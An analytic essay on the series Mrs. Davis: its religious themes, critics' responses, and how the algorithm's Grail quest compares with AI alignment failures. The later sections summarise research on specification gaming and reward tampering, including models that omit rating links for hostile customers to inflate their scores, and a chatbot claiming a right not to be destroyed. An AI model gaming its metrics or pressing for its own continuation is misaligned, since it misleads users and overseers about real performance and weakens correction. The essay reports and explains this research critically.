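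Hernandez likes characters who have a passion. She told WVXU that the physicists of *The Big Bang Theory* were passionate about science, and that she was curious about women totally committed to God because that was so far outside her own experience. She wanted Simone's faith to be sincere. In Connolly's *Mrs. Davis Star Betty Gilpin and Creator Tara Hernandez Reveal the Truth About Jay*, she says that being a nun couldn't be "just a cool costume" for someone on a motorcycle.

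In Rotten Tomatoes' *Betty Gilpin & Co. on Deciphering Mrs. Davis*, Lindelof says that nuns believe in God and Jesus quite literally, and that technology with enough data might begin to disprove what they believe. He also worried that an AI could imitate Jesus. In Den of Geek's *Mrs. Davis Pits a Nun vs. a God-like AI*, he asked how close we were to an AI that says it is Jesus and draws on all of scripture to advise people. Neither fear comes true in the series, where Jesus is real.

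### What Simone has against the algorithm

As a child, when she was still called Lizzie, Simone sat in the audience at her parents' magic show and pretended to be a stranger picked at random. The act ended each night when her father came to collect her. The New Republic's *Mrs. Davis Is Weirder Than Anything AI Could Dream Up* traces her hatred of the algorithm to this routine. After playing a nobody in the trick, she could go back to being a talented girl with a flawed father who loved her. If the trick had never ended, she would have stayed anonymous and alone. The algorithm's users live inside quests and staged events that don't end.

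The secrets of her mother, Celeste, were more dangerous. Lizzie was hit by a crossbow bolt when she broke into the office where Celeste was working on a hidden project. She met Wiley in the hospital.

As an adult, Simone breaks up cons that rely on stagecraft. In the first episode, she rides a white horse to the scene of a fake car crash in which a sex worker appears to have been decapitated. The algorithm exposes tricks too. According to Sojourners, a Christian magazine, it reveals the sleight of hand behind every magic trick and counts the cards in every poker game. The difference may be consent. People who buy a ticket to a magic show want to be fooled, and the algorithm spoils the show for them, while Simone protects people who don't know they are watching a performance.

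Monty gave Simone another reason to oppose the algorithm. Looper describes a scene in which Monty visits the convent and asks why a machine that could destroy magic wouldn't destroy a place like this next. He then apparently died in the acid, and three years later the algorithm arranged the convent's sale, so from Simone's point of view he was right.

The Los Angeles Times column *The creators of 'Mrs. Davis' have a radical idea for AI* (2023) compares Simone, the nun, with the Luddites, who broke machines at the beginning of the Industrial Revolution. Its writer, Brian Merchant, who was finishing three years of work on a book about the Luddites, argues that they understood the machines and had specific complaints about how the machines affected their work and lives. He argues that the same is true of Simone and the algorithm.

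She also refuses to use the algorithm's name or to call it "she". The New Republic says that she regards naming the algorithm as the great sin of the era, because doing so treats a computer as a person and confuses a story with the world. She has some support in the resistance, where one leader protests that "Nobody calls Facebook 'Doug'!" Merchant gives a more practical reason to agree with her, which is that people trust other people more than machines and so will use a program more eagerly if it seems human.

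The habit of calling the algorithm "she" is hard to break. Lindelof told WVXU that people naturally see a person in technology they rely on, and he himself said "her users or its users". In Word on Fire's *“Mrs. Davis” and Getting Off the Grid* (2023), the Catholic bishop Robert Barron admires Simone's reply, "Not she, it", but also writes that humanity has succumbed to "her influence".

### Married to Jesus

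Christian tradition describes a nun as the bride of Christ, and the series takes this literally. Gilpin first imagined something more poetic, in which Simone might turn into a rose petal when she and Jay kissed, but the creators told her that Simone was in love with a guy named Jay. Viewers see him cook for Simone and laugh at her jokes before the second episode reveals that he is Jesus. Lindelof told Bennett, in *Jesus?! 'Mrs. Davis' creators Tara Hernandez & Damon Lindelof unpack that holy reveal*, that Simone never wonders whether she is imagining him, and that the show was never going to be about a nun losing her faith.

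In the fourth episode, Jay asks Simone to take a cake to the Pope, and the baker in Rome mentions that many others have come to him with the same request. Simone eats the cake and chokes on it. SlashFilm's *Mrs. Davis Makes a Crisis of Faith All-Too-Literal* reads the choking as a joke about how hard she finds it to swallow that she may not matter much to Jay. Two episodes earlier, JQ had told her that the algorithm calls all sorts of people the chosen one, and now she hears something similar about Jay, her husband. Even so, she doubts only her place in his life, not that he exists.

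Simone is an unusual representative of religious faith. In Digital Trends' *Betty Gilpin and Damon Lindelof on their wild new sci-fi show*, Gilpin asks what faith is if someone has given you proof. She thinks Simone risks nothing by believing, whereas Mother Superior takes a risk. Gilpin grew up with both religion and a knowledge of how illusions work, because her parents are actors and her father is also an Episcopal priest.

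### Magic and "forcing"

Teller, of the duo Penn & Teller, was the series' magic consultant. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Teller Speaks on the Enduring Appeal of Magic*, he describes a magician's force as "a false sense of free action" that comes from a tightly controlled choice. The magician can steer the spectator's hand, for example by pushing the right card forward just as the spectator reaches for the deck. Or the magician can allow a free choice and make every card lead to the same ending.

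Lindelof asked in the Los Angeles Times whether algorithms force our decisions, so that software produces choices we believe are our own. While he and Hernandez were developing the series, the news was full of Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users for political campaigns. Lindelof said that social media sites were harvesting data to sell people ideas as well as products. Merchant, not Lindelof, added that religion may also force our decisions, and did so long before consumer technology.

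The plot gives Merchant some support. TV Obsessive points out that Simone receives two quests in the first episode. Jay's Boss wants her to face the algorithm, which Jay thinks is an enormous mistake, and the algorithm wants her to find the Grail. She appears to be working for one side against the other, but in the whale she learns that the Boss, Mary, has been using the algorithm to guide her to the Grail, as The Mary Sue's *The Irreverent Mysticism in Mrs. Davis Is Exactly What We Need Right Now* notes. Obeying either one would have sent her toward the Grail.

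Wiley's men have even less freedom from the algorithm. They think they are hiding from it, but according to The American Conservative's *Strange Bedfellows*, it has been using the servers in their headquarters as its home base. Sojourners raises the question of whether resistance in such a world can mean anything, or whether the rebels are also playing a part someone wrote for them.

Simone's last decision is different because a force depends on hiding something from the person who chooses, and by the time she drinks from the Grail, nobody is hiding anything important about it. Joy has told her why the algorithm probably wants it gone, and Mary has told her that she will never see Jay again. She could still put the cup down. This doesn't settle whether anyone has free will, and according to SlashFilm, the series is less about that than about how people tell stories of this kind.

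### Faith against the machine?

Lindelof's comparison of proxies with Moses makes believers and users look alike, since both rely on somebody else's report of a voice they can't hear. He told WVXU that God "proxied" in the Old Testament and the New. Simone can talk to Jesus over lunch, but even she takes orders from the Boss through Jay for years without knowing who the Boss is.

Not all the other Catholics in the story side with Simone. Mother Superior trusts that the algorithm furthers God's will, according to Sojourners. The real Pope is in his cell because he turned to the algorithm for guidance after a spiritual experience left him unsatisfied, which Sojourners calls making it a false idol. Jesus seems to take this more gently, since the cake Simone ate was his apology to the Pope.

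Simone spends most of the series doing what the algorithm asked her to. She intends to destroy it by obeying, but until the last hour her obedience looks much like anyone else's, and she does more for it than its admirers do.

Hernandez wanted a contrast between the algorithm and religion. She told Bennett that the second episode sets the algorithm's "miracle" with the pianos beside the power of religion as "two opposing sides of the coin". Gilpin told Rotten Tomatoes that the church and the internet both began with people who wanted to ask big questions and connect with each other, and that both became institutions full of answers that cut people off. She instead contrasts an AI that tells people what they want to hear with a faith that nobody can explain.

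The New Republic also rejects a simple opposition between the nun and the algorithm, and says that the algorithm plainly improves many lives. But "Loving Mrs. Davis is easy; loving Jesus is hard," the review says. The algorithm also has no body, while the review points out how physical Simone's religion is, with its kisses, sword fights and rowdy nuns. The Mary Sue goes furthest and concludes that Heaven and Hell were allies. Simone does make peace with the algorithm, which she had blamed for more than it had done, but she still switches it off.

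### An idol, a tyrant or a substitute

Barron calls *Mrs. Davis* his favourite show, though he acknowledges that its theology is weird. He reads it as a story about idolatry, which means treating something people have made as though it were God. The algorithm knows nearly everything, can do nearly anything and arranges people's lives for them, so it has most of the qualities believers traditionally attribute to God. Barron says it also drains people of independence and discards them when they are no longer useful to it.

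Barron's reading suits the beginning of the series better than the end, when the algorithm sends Wiley home from his expiration alive and happier. Barron also describes Joy's app as an advertising system, which leaves out her plan to get people to help each other. His charge of hubris has some merit, though, since she did promise to improve the world. He advises readers to compare the time they spent on their phones last week with the time they spent praying.

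The American Conservative accepts Barron's word "idolatry" and adds a political one, "totalitarianism". People in the series have given up their freedom for comfort, and the magazine argues that tyranny by seduction is still tyranny. It reads Simone as the American Christian who retreats into a church and finds that the culture has followed her there, and Wiley and his muscular friends as the post-Christian right, whose answer to modern life draws more on Nietzsche. It concludes that the two may need an alliance but that victory comes through Jesus. In the story, neither Simone nor Wiley overpowers the algorithm, which shuts down because it promised to.

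In *The Saints and Algorithms of Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof's “Mrs. Davis”*, an essay for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Nicholas Russell (2023), a Catholic, contrasts a silent God with an algorithm that always answers. He asks whether people really want religion, or whether they would settle for a secular substitute that visibly delivers what religion only hints at. He objects to the substitute because he thinks people should practise virtue independently, without an app to reward them for it. But religions have also promised rewards for good behaviour, as the app's wings fairly clearly suggest, so the contrast is weaker than he implies. He also argues that surrender to God leaves room for doubt and turns people towards one another.

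*Mrs. Davis Tests the Limits of Science and Faith*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, raises the question of whether any sufficiently advanced algorithm will end up looking like humanity's idea of God. The article treats this as neither blasphemy nor a warning, and it is favorable to the show.

### Does the series take belief seriously?

*Mrs. Davis TV Series Review and Metamodernism* (Burgett, 2023), written for the evangelical *Christian Research Journal*, calls the show pretentious and blasphemous. Cole Burgett gave up after the third episode, in which Wiley holds a giant sword and swears at Jesus at length, and lightning strikes the sword. Burgett objects to the show's tone, not to anger at God, and says he has prayed some aggressive prayers himself. He finds the tone closer to parody than to an honest struggle, and as evidence he quotes Lindelof's remark that "epic and stupid" would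 make a good poster. Lindelof said this in an interview about that episode's sword contest, and Burgett stretches it to cover the show's whole treatment of faith.

*TV Review* (Mulderig, 2023), which covers two episodes for the Catholic news service OSV News, is milder. Mulderig finds the series theologically "deeply flawed" and in doubtful taste, but not anti-religious, and he likes the happy, close-knit convent.

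Sojourners, which discusses the whole season, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion from Burgett. It says the show takes marriage to Christ very seriously, and that Simone's unashamed love for Jesus keeps the mockery from turning cynical. The American Conservative admires her constant return to God but would prefer the show without the scenes of physical intimacy between Simone and Jesus. Sojourners considers those scenes part of what makes the marriage convincing.

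Amy Welborn's complaint in Angelus News, a Catholic publication, is harder to answer, because she knew how the story ended and liked much of it. She praises the joyful life of the convent and says she isn't offended. She objects to Jay, a limited Jesus cut off from the world in his café, and to Mary, whose reasons for what she does with the Grail are strange. Welborn thinks this damages the story as well as the theology. A series about what people get from an algorithm should have some idea of what Jesus offers that the algorithm can't, but she finds mostly "quirky tropes and mommy issues".

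The best reply to her is the goodbye in the last episode, which neither Burgett nor Mulderig had watched. Until then, Simone has a husband she can visit whenever she prays. She gives him up to set him free, and afterwards she has to believe without seeing him, as Mother Superior always has. Gilpin told Digital Trends that Simone learns the hard way that loving someone means accepting that they may not always be there. Lindelof expected Simone's faith to be at least as strong at the end as at the beginning.

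## How did its makers, critics and AI researchers read the series?

Hernandez and Lindelof had the idea for *Mrs. Davis* in early 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hernandez wished for an app that would tell them what to do. Lindelof wanted one too, but he told the Los Angeles Times that he wouldn't have trusted it, because every app on his phone was there to sell him things. He began to wonder what a benevolent app would look like. The Cambridge Analytica scandal added the worry that an app could also sell people ideas.

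Chatbots therefore had little influence on the writing. According to Weiss in *'Mrs. Davis' writers created their own AI algorithm*, the writers had already handed in all the scripts when ChatGPT became famous. Hernandez was glad, because otherwise "we wouldn't have gotten anything done." Gilpin told Salon (2023) that even during filming they hadn't known how topical the series would be. Critics, however, watched it in spring 2023, when ChatGPT was constantly in the news, and many reviewed it as a series about that kind of AI.

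### What the makers said about AI

Lindelof thought films had given AI a bad name by always having it get the nuclear codes and try to wipe people out or enslave them. He told WVXU that he couldn't see why an AI would want to kill us. He found it more interesting to imagine one that wanted to be seen and loved, as people do, and gave us what it thought we wanted. In Vulture's *'If That App Existed, It Would Replace God'*, he says the show's makers wanted "the opposite of exoskeletons crushing human skulls", and Hernandez says people would surrender to the algorithm willingly. The same article compares the algorithm's quests to *Pokémon Go*, a phone game that sends players outdoors to catch imaginary creatures, except that the quests involve good deeds instead.

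Lindelof's clearest example of a harmless-looking program doing harm was YouTube. Bullard's *Can AI be evil?* reports what he said at SXSW in March 2023. Lindelof said that AI undeniably does evil things, but he treated whether it is evil as a separate question. Effective AIs, he said, are very good at giving people exactly what they want. YouTube's algorithm finds videos that interest a viewer, even if they lead down a rabbit hole, because it can't tell one video's content from another's and uses only "the markers to keep you watching". Viewers would probably like it to ask, after seven hours, if they wanted to go outside, but nobody designed it to do that.

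Lindelof didn't mention alignment, but he was describing a system that uses signs that people will keep watching as a proxy for their enjoyment. His account is slightly too simple, because a recommendation system can also use information about a video's content. That information wouldn't fix the problem he describes, because software that could recognise a conspiracy theory would still recommend it if its only objective were to keep people watching.

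He blamed people more than machines, and said on the same occasion, "We're primarily evil, I think." Hernandez was more hopeful. She thought people would be okay as long as they governed themselves. In *Mrs. Davis Has Something Important to Say About the Dangers of AI*, she told Johnston that AI could go on making us better people if we were careful how we used it. She wanted the series to follow Simone's view of the algorithm instead of his or her own.

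Lindelof wasn't consistent about whether an AI can want anything. He told WVXU about an AI that wanted love, but in the same month he told the Los Angeles Times that ChatGPT "doesn't want anything. We want things." He may have meant "want" differently for a fictional character than for a product. Simone and Joy disagree about much the same question in the finale, when one talks about the algorithm's subconscious and the other about its code.

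### Apps that hold attention

In the reading closest to the YouTube remark, *Mrs. Davis* makes fun of apps that compete for people's time. Merchant, the columnist who compared Simone to the Luddites, calls the algorithm "more TikTok than SkyNet" because it tries to immerse and entertain its users. He thinks it picks out "main characters" to keep everyone else engrossed, and that a nun who despises AI makes great content. If so, Simone was useful to the algorithm even while she refused to speak to it.

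Lindelof gave this reading some support. He kept returning to screen addiction when he talked to Merchant, and said every parent he met felt that they and their children spent too much time on screens and didn't know how to stop. Similarly, Gilpin told Salon that she snatched screens away from her two-year-old daughter "like they're poison" while being completely addicted to YouTube herself.

Russell draws his evidence from the background of the scenes, where Simone is surrounded by people with earbuds in who seem to be in constant private conversation with the algorithm. Viewers rarely learn what they are talking about. He compares this to the endless dialogue of the faithful in prayer. It also looks a lot like a train full of people on their phones, where an onlooker can see that everyone is absorbed but not in what. The show's promoters joked about this at its Hollywood premiere, where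 men in suits with devices pressed to their ears asked arriving guests whether they minded being spoken to by proxy. Merchant noticed phones lighting up all over the theatre within seconds of the end.

The plot doesn't fit this reading completely. An app that makes its money from attention has to keep people looking at it, but the algorithm sends its users to move pianos and pedal exercise bikes, and never seems to show them advertisements. It keeps them through their wish for approval, which Gilpin described to Rotten Tomatoes as "a feedback loop of validation". In this, the algorithm is probably closer to the likes and follower counts on social media, which can bring people back to an app even after a day away from it.

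### Corporate power, and a review that mentions alignment

Lindelof's remark that corporations make algorithms to sell us things suggests that the series satirizes corporate power, with AI as the corporations' tool. The best evidence for this reading is in the finale, which reveals that the algorithm billions of people obey began as a pitch to a restaurant chain. Gilpin told Uproxx that viewers expect something ominous in the sky and learn that the "evil, narcissistic calls are coming from inside the house". She took this to be about each person's desires more than about companies. But she also said that the real race to perfect AI, without anyone stopping to ask what it was for, terrified her.

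*Mrs. Davis* is hard to read as a satire of corporate power because it has no corporate villain. Such a satire would normally have someone profit, but the chain turns the app down, Joy gives the code away, and nobody appears to get rich from it. Its smaller and stranger idea is that a company's way of talking about customers could go on governing people's lives without the company. Russell makes a related point when he says that a person wrote the algorithm's commands, so its users are really talking to "a kind of frozen human simulacrum". He adds that a system's rules are only as good as the people who know when not to apply them.

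In his review for The New Republic, Phillip Maciak focuses more on the people who own AI today. The review, which Rotten Tomatoes dates to 15 May 2023, three days before the finale, is one of the few that mention alignment by name. Maciak begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had just written in *Time* that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. Yudkowsky wanted all development to stop, and Maciak takes him to imply that it could restart only after everyone involved had a firm plan for alignment. Maciak also mentions an open letter in which Elon Musk and others asked for a slowdown.

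Maciak then cites Emily M. Bender, a computational linguist who thinks such warnings work as advertisements, because a company that worries in public about the terrible power of its product is also telling everyone how powerful it is. Bender and her colleagues say that stories about killer machines get in the way of dealing with problems such as the exploitation of workers, large-scale data theft, and the concentration of power among technology executives and investors. Maciak says they are worried about the people, not the AI, and he thinks the makers of *Mrs. Davis* are too.

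Maciak brings up alignment mainly to agree with someone who thinks it is the wrong thing to worry about. He worries instead that the algorithm's users lose their autonomy, or any desire for it. His example is the man who blows up a truckload of the convent's jam. The man longs for his wings but seems strangely detached from what he is doing to the people around him. Maciak doesn't discuss the rule about the Holy Grail, the part of the plot closest to what alignment researchers study.

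Bender's argument is stronger against AI companies than against Yudkowsky, who wanted the whole industry shut down and had no AI product to sell. Maciak himself objects that Yudkowsky's fears are familiar from films, and says *The Terminator* has "the exact same concerns about AI alignment". But a film about a danger doesn't make the danger less likely. The resemblance is also loose, since Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat, while a misaligned AI need not see anyone as an enemy. The algorithm in *Mrs. Davis*, for example, ruins Simone's life while trying to get her to do it a favour.

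### "Super dumb"

Lindelof shared Joy's opinion of algorithms in the finale. According to Weiss, he told The Hollywood Reporter before the premiere that chatbots "instantly reveal themselves to be idiots" when asked to do something outside their programming. He told Johnston that an AI could be very good at *Jeopardy!* or the bar exam and still not be intelligent. He told Rotten Tomatoes that algorithms haven't lived on this planet as we have, so they can only tell us what they think we want to hear. Johnston had some evidence for Lindelof's view, because ChatGPT kept describing *Mrs. Davis* as a "multigenerational family drama" when Johnston asked it to write questions for the cast.

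Gilpin called the algorithm "a robot puppy". She told Connolly that we give AI a lot of credit when it only wants to make us happy, which "says more about us than it says about it". In her Salon interview, she used the same phrase to express a different worry, asking whether we stop becoming interesting, well-rounded, good people if a robot puppy is always telling us who we are and what to do. The algorithm wouldn't have to be clever to have that effect, so her description is less comforting than it first sounds.

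Collins, who reviewed the season for Vulture, welcomed Joy's speech at a time when technology companies were promoting AI as a replacement for nearly all human work. He called the real AI programs "moronic" and said they plagiarised Wikipedia and drew people with 17 fingers. He thought they were no more intelligent than the early video game *Pong* was skilled at table tennis.

Lindelof was wrong to say that a system is good only at the one thing somebody built it for. By late 2026, a single general-purpose model can pass the bar exam, write working software and prove new theorems. The joke about fingers is also out of date. One blogger, looking back at the series about three years later, remembered thinking of the algorithm as less an AI than a souped-up voice assistant or chatbot, and pointed out that the industry has since released exactly that.

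Lindelof's other claim, that algorithms tell us what they think we want to hear, doesn't depend on their being stupid. A more capable system might be better at it. Joy's line is also right if it describes the algorithm's goal rather than its abilities. The algorithm can coordinate billions of people and track down every 1948 Wurlitzer, but it uses those abilities to get rid of a cup for a ridiculous reason. Collins seems to find the word "dumb" reassuring, but the convent was lost even though the reason was ridiculous.

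### Human invention against formula

Maciak ends his review with a defence of art. He had first heard of Yudkowsky because of a tweet saying that students who got ChatGPT to write their essays were showing that they could do the mediocre-essay-writing jobs for which universities were training them. Maciak thought this kind of talk showed contempt for art by treating writing as a problem for engineers to solve. He accepts that ChatGPT can mimic and combine what exists, but says that watching *Mrs. Davis* felt like seeing something "genuinely, dangerously new". He finds that novelty in everything except the show's picture of AI, because the algorithm's benefits are the clichés of technology's optimists and its risks are those of the pessimists.

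The timing made this reading popular, because the finale came out during the Hollywood writers' strike that began in May 2023, partly over the use of AI. Rowles (2023), in *The Joyfully Bonkers 'Mrs. Davis' Finale Is the Anti-Algorithm*, calls the series some of the best proof imaginable that AI should never replace writers, because no AI could have come up with the plot. He described it to ChatGPT and got the answer that it could make an "engaging and unique story" but would need careful storytelling and well-developed characters. Rowles replied that Hernandez and Lindelof had provided both.

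Gilpin agreed with the writers. She told Uproxx that companies trying to hand creative work to AI had misunderstood their audiences, who want human experience rather than a perfect simulation of it. When she watched her parents on stage, she had felt something like magic pass between the actors, and she didn't think AI could produce it. She later wrote an open letter to Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actor", in which she called Norwood "Property without zits or opinions", according to The A.V. Club's *Betty Gilpin writes letter to AI ingénue Tilly Norwood*.

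Lindelof was less strict. He told the Los Angeles Times that he was open to using ChatGPT to suggest ideas in a writers' room, and compared AI to a hammer, which can build a house or bash someone's brains in. But he said that no AI would make the world's greatest cheeseburger until a human had made it first, because AI can't taste one. He admitted to Collider that people, including him, say they want something original and then choose what they already know. That habit had already made much of television formulaic before algorithms were involved.

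The episode titles complicate the contrast. The writers' title-making program, which apparently named itself "Larry Bel-Air", produced "Zwei Sie Piel mit Seitung Sie Wirtschaftung" for the second episode, which looks like German but isn't. Gilpin offered the titles to Uproxx as evidence of how badly AI imitates people. Yet the writers knew the nonsense was funny enough to keep. The titles suit *Mrs. Davis*, and a viewer who didn't know about the program might well admire whoever thought of them.

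Rowles's claim about what no AI could do will also be harder to defend as the technology improves. The benchmark *VAHBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on making long videos, includes a satire about a supposedly all-knowing algorithm. The agent has to deliver five finished episodes, with titles, subtitles and a cover. The heroine, Zoe, discovers that the algorithm named her in a prediction before she entered its system, and she ends the story by showing that people are responsible for what it does, which is fairly close to one of the lessons critics drew from *Mrs. Davis*. But the instructions give the agent the plot, the settings and a recurring line, "Prediction is not permission", so an agent could do well without inventing much. They also specify a "clean five-step escalation", unlike the plot of *Mrs. Davis*, which includes the Pope, a whale and a sneaker commercial.

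### Critics who wanted more

Collins praised Joy's speech but wrote that the show's valuable insights "kind of begin and end there", which he called a problem with the whole series. In earlier notes, collected in *Posts Tagged 'mrs. davis'* (Collins, 2023), he complained after two episodes that the series was too timid to commit to its own story and was instead "a thing about being the thing". By the fifth episode he was enjoying it more and found it much funnier than *Lost*, but he still described it as "one big metatextual tap dance".

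Clayton Purdom, in Primetimer's *Peacock's Mrs. Davis Tries to Zany Up Our Boring Dystopia*, had a similar reservation. He thinks the most original idea in the series is that AI "will suck", meaning it will be boring and clichéd and will coddle us. He connects this with the critic Mark Fisher's phrase "boring dystopia". But he asks whether any of it matters if the plot is full of clichés because the algorithm loves them. He allows that the sense of pointlessness may be deliberate, and he liked the "endearingly loopy" finale. Berman also recommended the series, but found that its pace and wit sometimes hid uneven development of its characters and themes.

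Purdom's objection is the more serious one. Once the algorithm can stage anything, a viewer has no reason to be surprised by a coincidence or worried by a threat. The writers joke about this in a scene where two prisoners keep accusing each other of being the algorithm's plant, because each thing that happens to them seems more clichéd than the last. But other scenes matter in the way Purdom wants because the algorithm didn't arrange them. Nobody planned for Monty to die inside the piano, and nobody tells Celeste to apologise to her daughter.

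If Collins means that the series' only idea about AI is that AI is stupid, he is too hard on it. The scarcity of wings and the lie to Celeste are both good ideas about how a system can influence people by giving them what they want, and neither depends on the system being stupid. But he has a point about the finale. Joy takes a few minutes to explain what went wrong, agrees that it is dumb, and goes back to her grandmother's birthday without anyone asking her what she should have done instead.

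### What AI researchers did with it

AI researchers seem to have written very little about *Mrs. Davis*. A search for research papers that mention it found two. Three web searches for posts about it on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss alignment, and similar sites found none. These searches could have missed a post, and they wouldn't necessarily have found comments.

One of the two papers uses the series only as one entry in a long list. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) of Google DeepMind examined whether modern AI would behave better than the machines in science fiction. They had a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. It listed 824, including *Mrs. Davis*. For each work, the model recalled the important decisions, described what the machine did and made up better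 and worse alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. Because the model worked from memory rather than from scripts, it made some mistakes, such as giving Skynet the motive of protecting the planet.

The model also generated rules that would have prevented the bad decisions. The researchers combined these into "constitutions", lists of principles that an AI receives along with its instructions. They then tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on a small part of the collection, 51 questions with 264 answers that three people had labelled as desirable or not. The main results cover the 189 answers on which all three agreed.

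| What the researchers compared with the human labels | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Decisions the machines made in the stories | 21.2% |
| Random answers | 52.4% |
| Gemini without a constitution | 79.4% |
| Gemini with the best constitution | 95.8% |
| Gemini told to swap good and bad, without a constitution | 23.3% |
| Gemini told to swap good and bad, with the best constitution | 92.3% |

The 51 questions come from six other works, including *The Terminator* and *WALL-E*, so none of these figures is about *Mrs. Davis*. The low score for fiction isn't surprising, since a plot like *The Terminator*'s depends on an AI that doesn't consult anyone before it acts. The constitutions also had an advantage, because Gemini judged only whether an answer broke the rules when there was a constitution. Otherwise it judged whether the answer was desirable, which is a vaguer question.

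The paper's analysis of bad decisions is more relevant to the series. The researchers had a language model label the reasons for bad decisions in 783 of the works, and the most common was "misinterpretation of directives", at 14.8%. They think this plot device no longer matches reality. Their main example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that is told to make paperclips and turns everything into them, including people. Gemini rejected that course of action when the researchers offered it. They conclude that an AI that misunderstands simple instructions might be powerful in some narrow way but is unlikely to be powerful in general, and call this the "Paperclip Paradox".

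The researchers don't apply this to *Mrs. Davis*, but if they are right, an algorithm that runs much of the world yet can't understand a sentence from a staff manual could hardly exist. They are probably right that a very capable AI would know what "our Holy Grail" means. Their test can't show much more than that, because picking the right answer from a list is different from acting on it without a list. As they acknowledge, Gemini may also have done well because it already knew the stories, and their results don't rule out an AI that hides its real objectives.

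The other paper, Fay and Flöther's *Giving AI a voice* (2025), discusses the ending. On 26 January 2025, they interviewed ChatGPT 4o mini about how people should treat AI. It said that the most important right for an AI would be the right not to be destroyed arbitrarily. They then asked what it thought of the fact that Mrs. Davis "has shut herself down". ChatGPT called this "a profound moment of agency" and said that an AI might claim a right to end its existence as well as to continue it.

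That isn't really what happens in the series, where the algorithm shuts down because Simone asks it to and it had promised to. Neither the question nor the answer mentioned Simone. Fay and Flöther were impressed by how self-reflective ChatGPT seemed, but its answers may only have reflected the way they framed their questions. When they asked why it would want to retire, it listed several reasons, including boredom and the possibility that people had come to depend on it too much. Later in the same answer, it wrote that it had no personal desires and wouldn't want to retire at all.

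## Does the Grail error resemble real alignment failures?

Joy's explanation of the quest describes two separate faults in the algorithm. It takes a figure of speech literally, and it responds to an impossible target by trying to get rid of the standard. Either fault could occur alone. If the manual had read "Our highest aim is 100% customer satisfaction", the algorithm would have had no metaphor to misread, but it would still have had a reason to look for a way around an impossible target. If the manual had called 80% satisfaction the Holy Grail, the algorithm might have reached 80% honestly while still taking the phrase to mean the actual relic.

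AI researchers have documented many cases that resemble the second fault. They weren't writing about *Mrs. Davis*, so how well their cases fit the story is a matter of interpretation.

### The boat that went in circles

Joy's word "gaming" is close to the technical term, specification gaming. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind discussed a collection of about 60 examples. Many came from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and gradually does more of whatever earns a numerical reward.

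One program learned to play a boat-racing game called *Coast Runners*. Its designers wanted it to finish the race as quickly as possible, and to help it learn, they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. It ended up going in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over.

The boat program had no language, so it didn't misread an instruction. Its situation also differed from the algorithm's in that it could have finished the race but scored higher by circling.

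The boat's learning method did exactly what it should with the rewards it received, and Krakovna and colleagues blame the way the designers specified the task. This explanation differs from Johnston's reading of the finale of *Mrs. Davis*, that an AI is only code and code is fallible. Krakovna and colleagues add that a very good learner may find a loophole that a poorer one would miss, so a small mistake in the instructions matters more as systems improve. On this view, a less capable program might never have thought of the Grail quest, which Joy attributes to stupidity.

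They also describe a problem closer to destroying a standard, which they call reward tampering. An objective has to exist somewhere physical, such as a file on a computer or the preferences in somebody's head, and a system that acts in the world may be able to change it. Their example is a traffic program that is supposed to satisfy its users. It could give them useful directions or nudge them into choosing destinations that are easier to reach, and either would earn it a high reward. The algorithm seems to attempt something similar with the Grail, but it picks the wrong object, because its rule is in its code and destroying the cup doesn't change that rule.

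### A hundred customers

Suppose that a restaurant has 100 customers, that 90 of them are satisfied, and that the owner tells a program to raise this score to 100%:

score = 100% × (customers recorded as satisfied ÷ customers counted)

The program could serve the other ten better. It could also talk them into giving a higher rating, or drop them from the count.

| What the program does | Recorded as satisfied | Counted | Score | Really satisfied |
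|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 100 | 90% | 90 of 100 |
| Serves the other ten better | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100 of 100 |
| Talks the ten into a higher rating | 100 | 100 | 100% | 90 of 100 |
| Drops the ten from the count | 90 | 90 | 100% | 90 of 100 |
| Destroys a cup | 90 | 100 | 90% | 90 of 100 |

The formula gives the same result for good service, persuasion and deletion, so a program guided only by it has no incentive to provide good service. The incentive may even run the other way, because serving ten better meals takes more work than deleting ten names. The owner could tell the methods apart by looking at the last column, but an owner who could measure that directly wouldn't need a stand-in.

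The quest is only a loose parable of specification gaming, because destroying a cup changes neither the number of satisfied customers nor the total number of customers. Shutting down the algorithm doesn't give it a perfect score either, because with no customers the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

Another part of the series better matches dropping people from the count, though the show doesn't use it that way. Unhappy users report to a pyramid on a set date, supposedly to die. If the algorithm had really killed them, its percentage of satisfied customers would have gone up. But Wiley comes out alive and happier than he went in, which is much closer to serving the other ten.

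In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested whether real language models would avoid collecting ratings from unhappy customers. The models played a customer-service agent for an invented software company, with instructions to end every conversation with a link where the customer could leave a rating. Some simulated customers were friendly and some were belligerent. The researchers measured how much more often a model left out the link for the belligerent ones, since doing so would raise the agent's ratings without helping anybody. This was one of eight settings in the study, and every leading model tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most of them.

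### Goodhart's law

Before the owner told the program to raise the score, nobody was trying to influence it, so it was probably a fair guide to how customers felt. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the research, puts this in symbols. Let r\*(x, y) be the real value of an answer y to a request x, and let r̃(x, y) be the score that training uses in its place. The gap between them is

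Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y).

Early in training, answers with high scores are usually better. As training continues, the model reaches unusual answers whose scores come mostly from superficial features and no longer reflect quality. On a definition that the survey takes from earlier work, reward hacking begins when raising the score lowers the expected real value, so an imperfect score alone doesn't amount to reward hacking.

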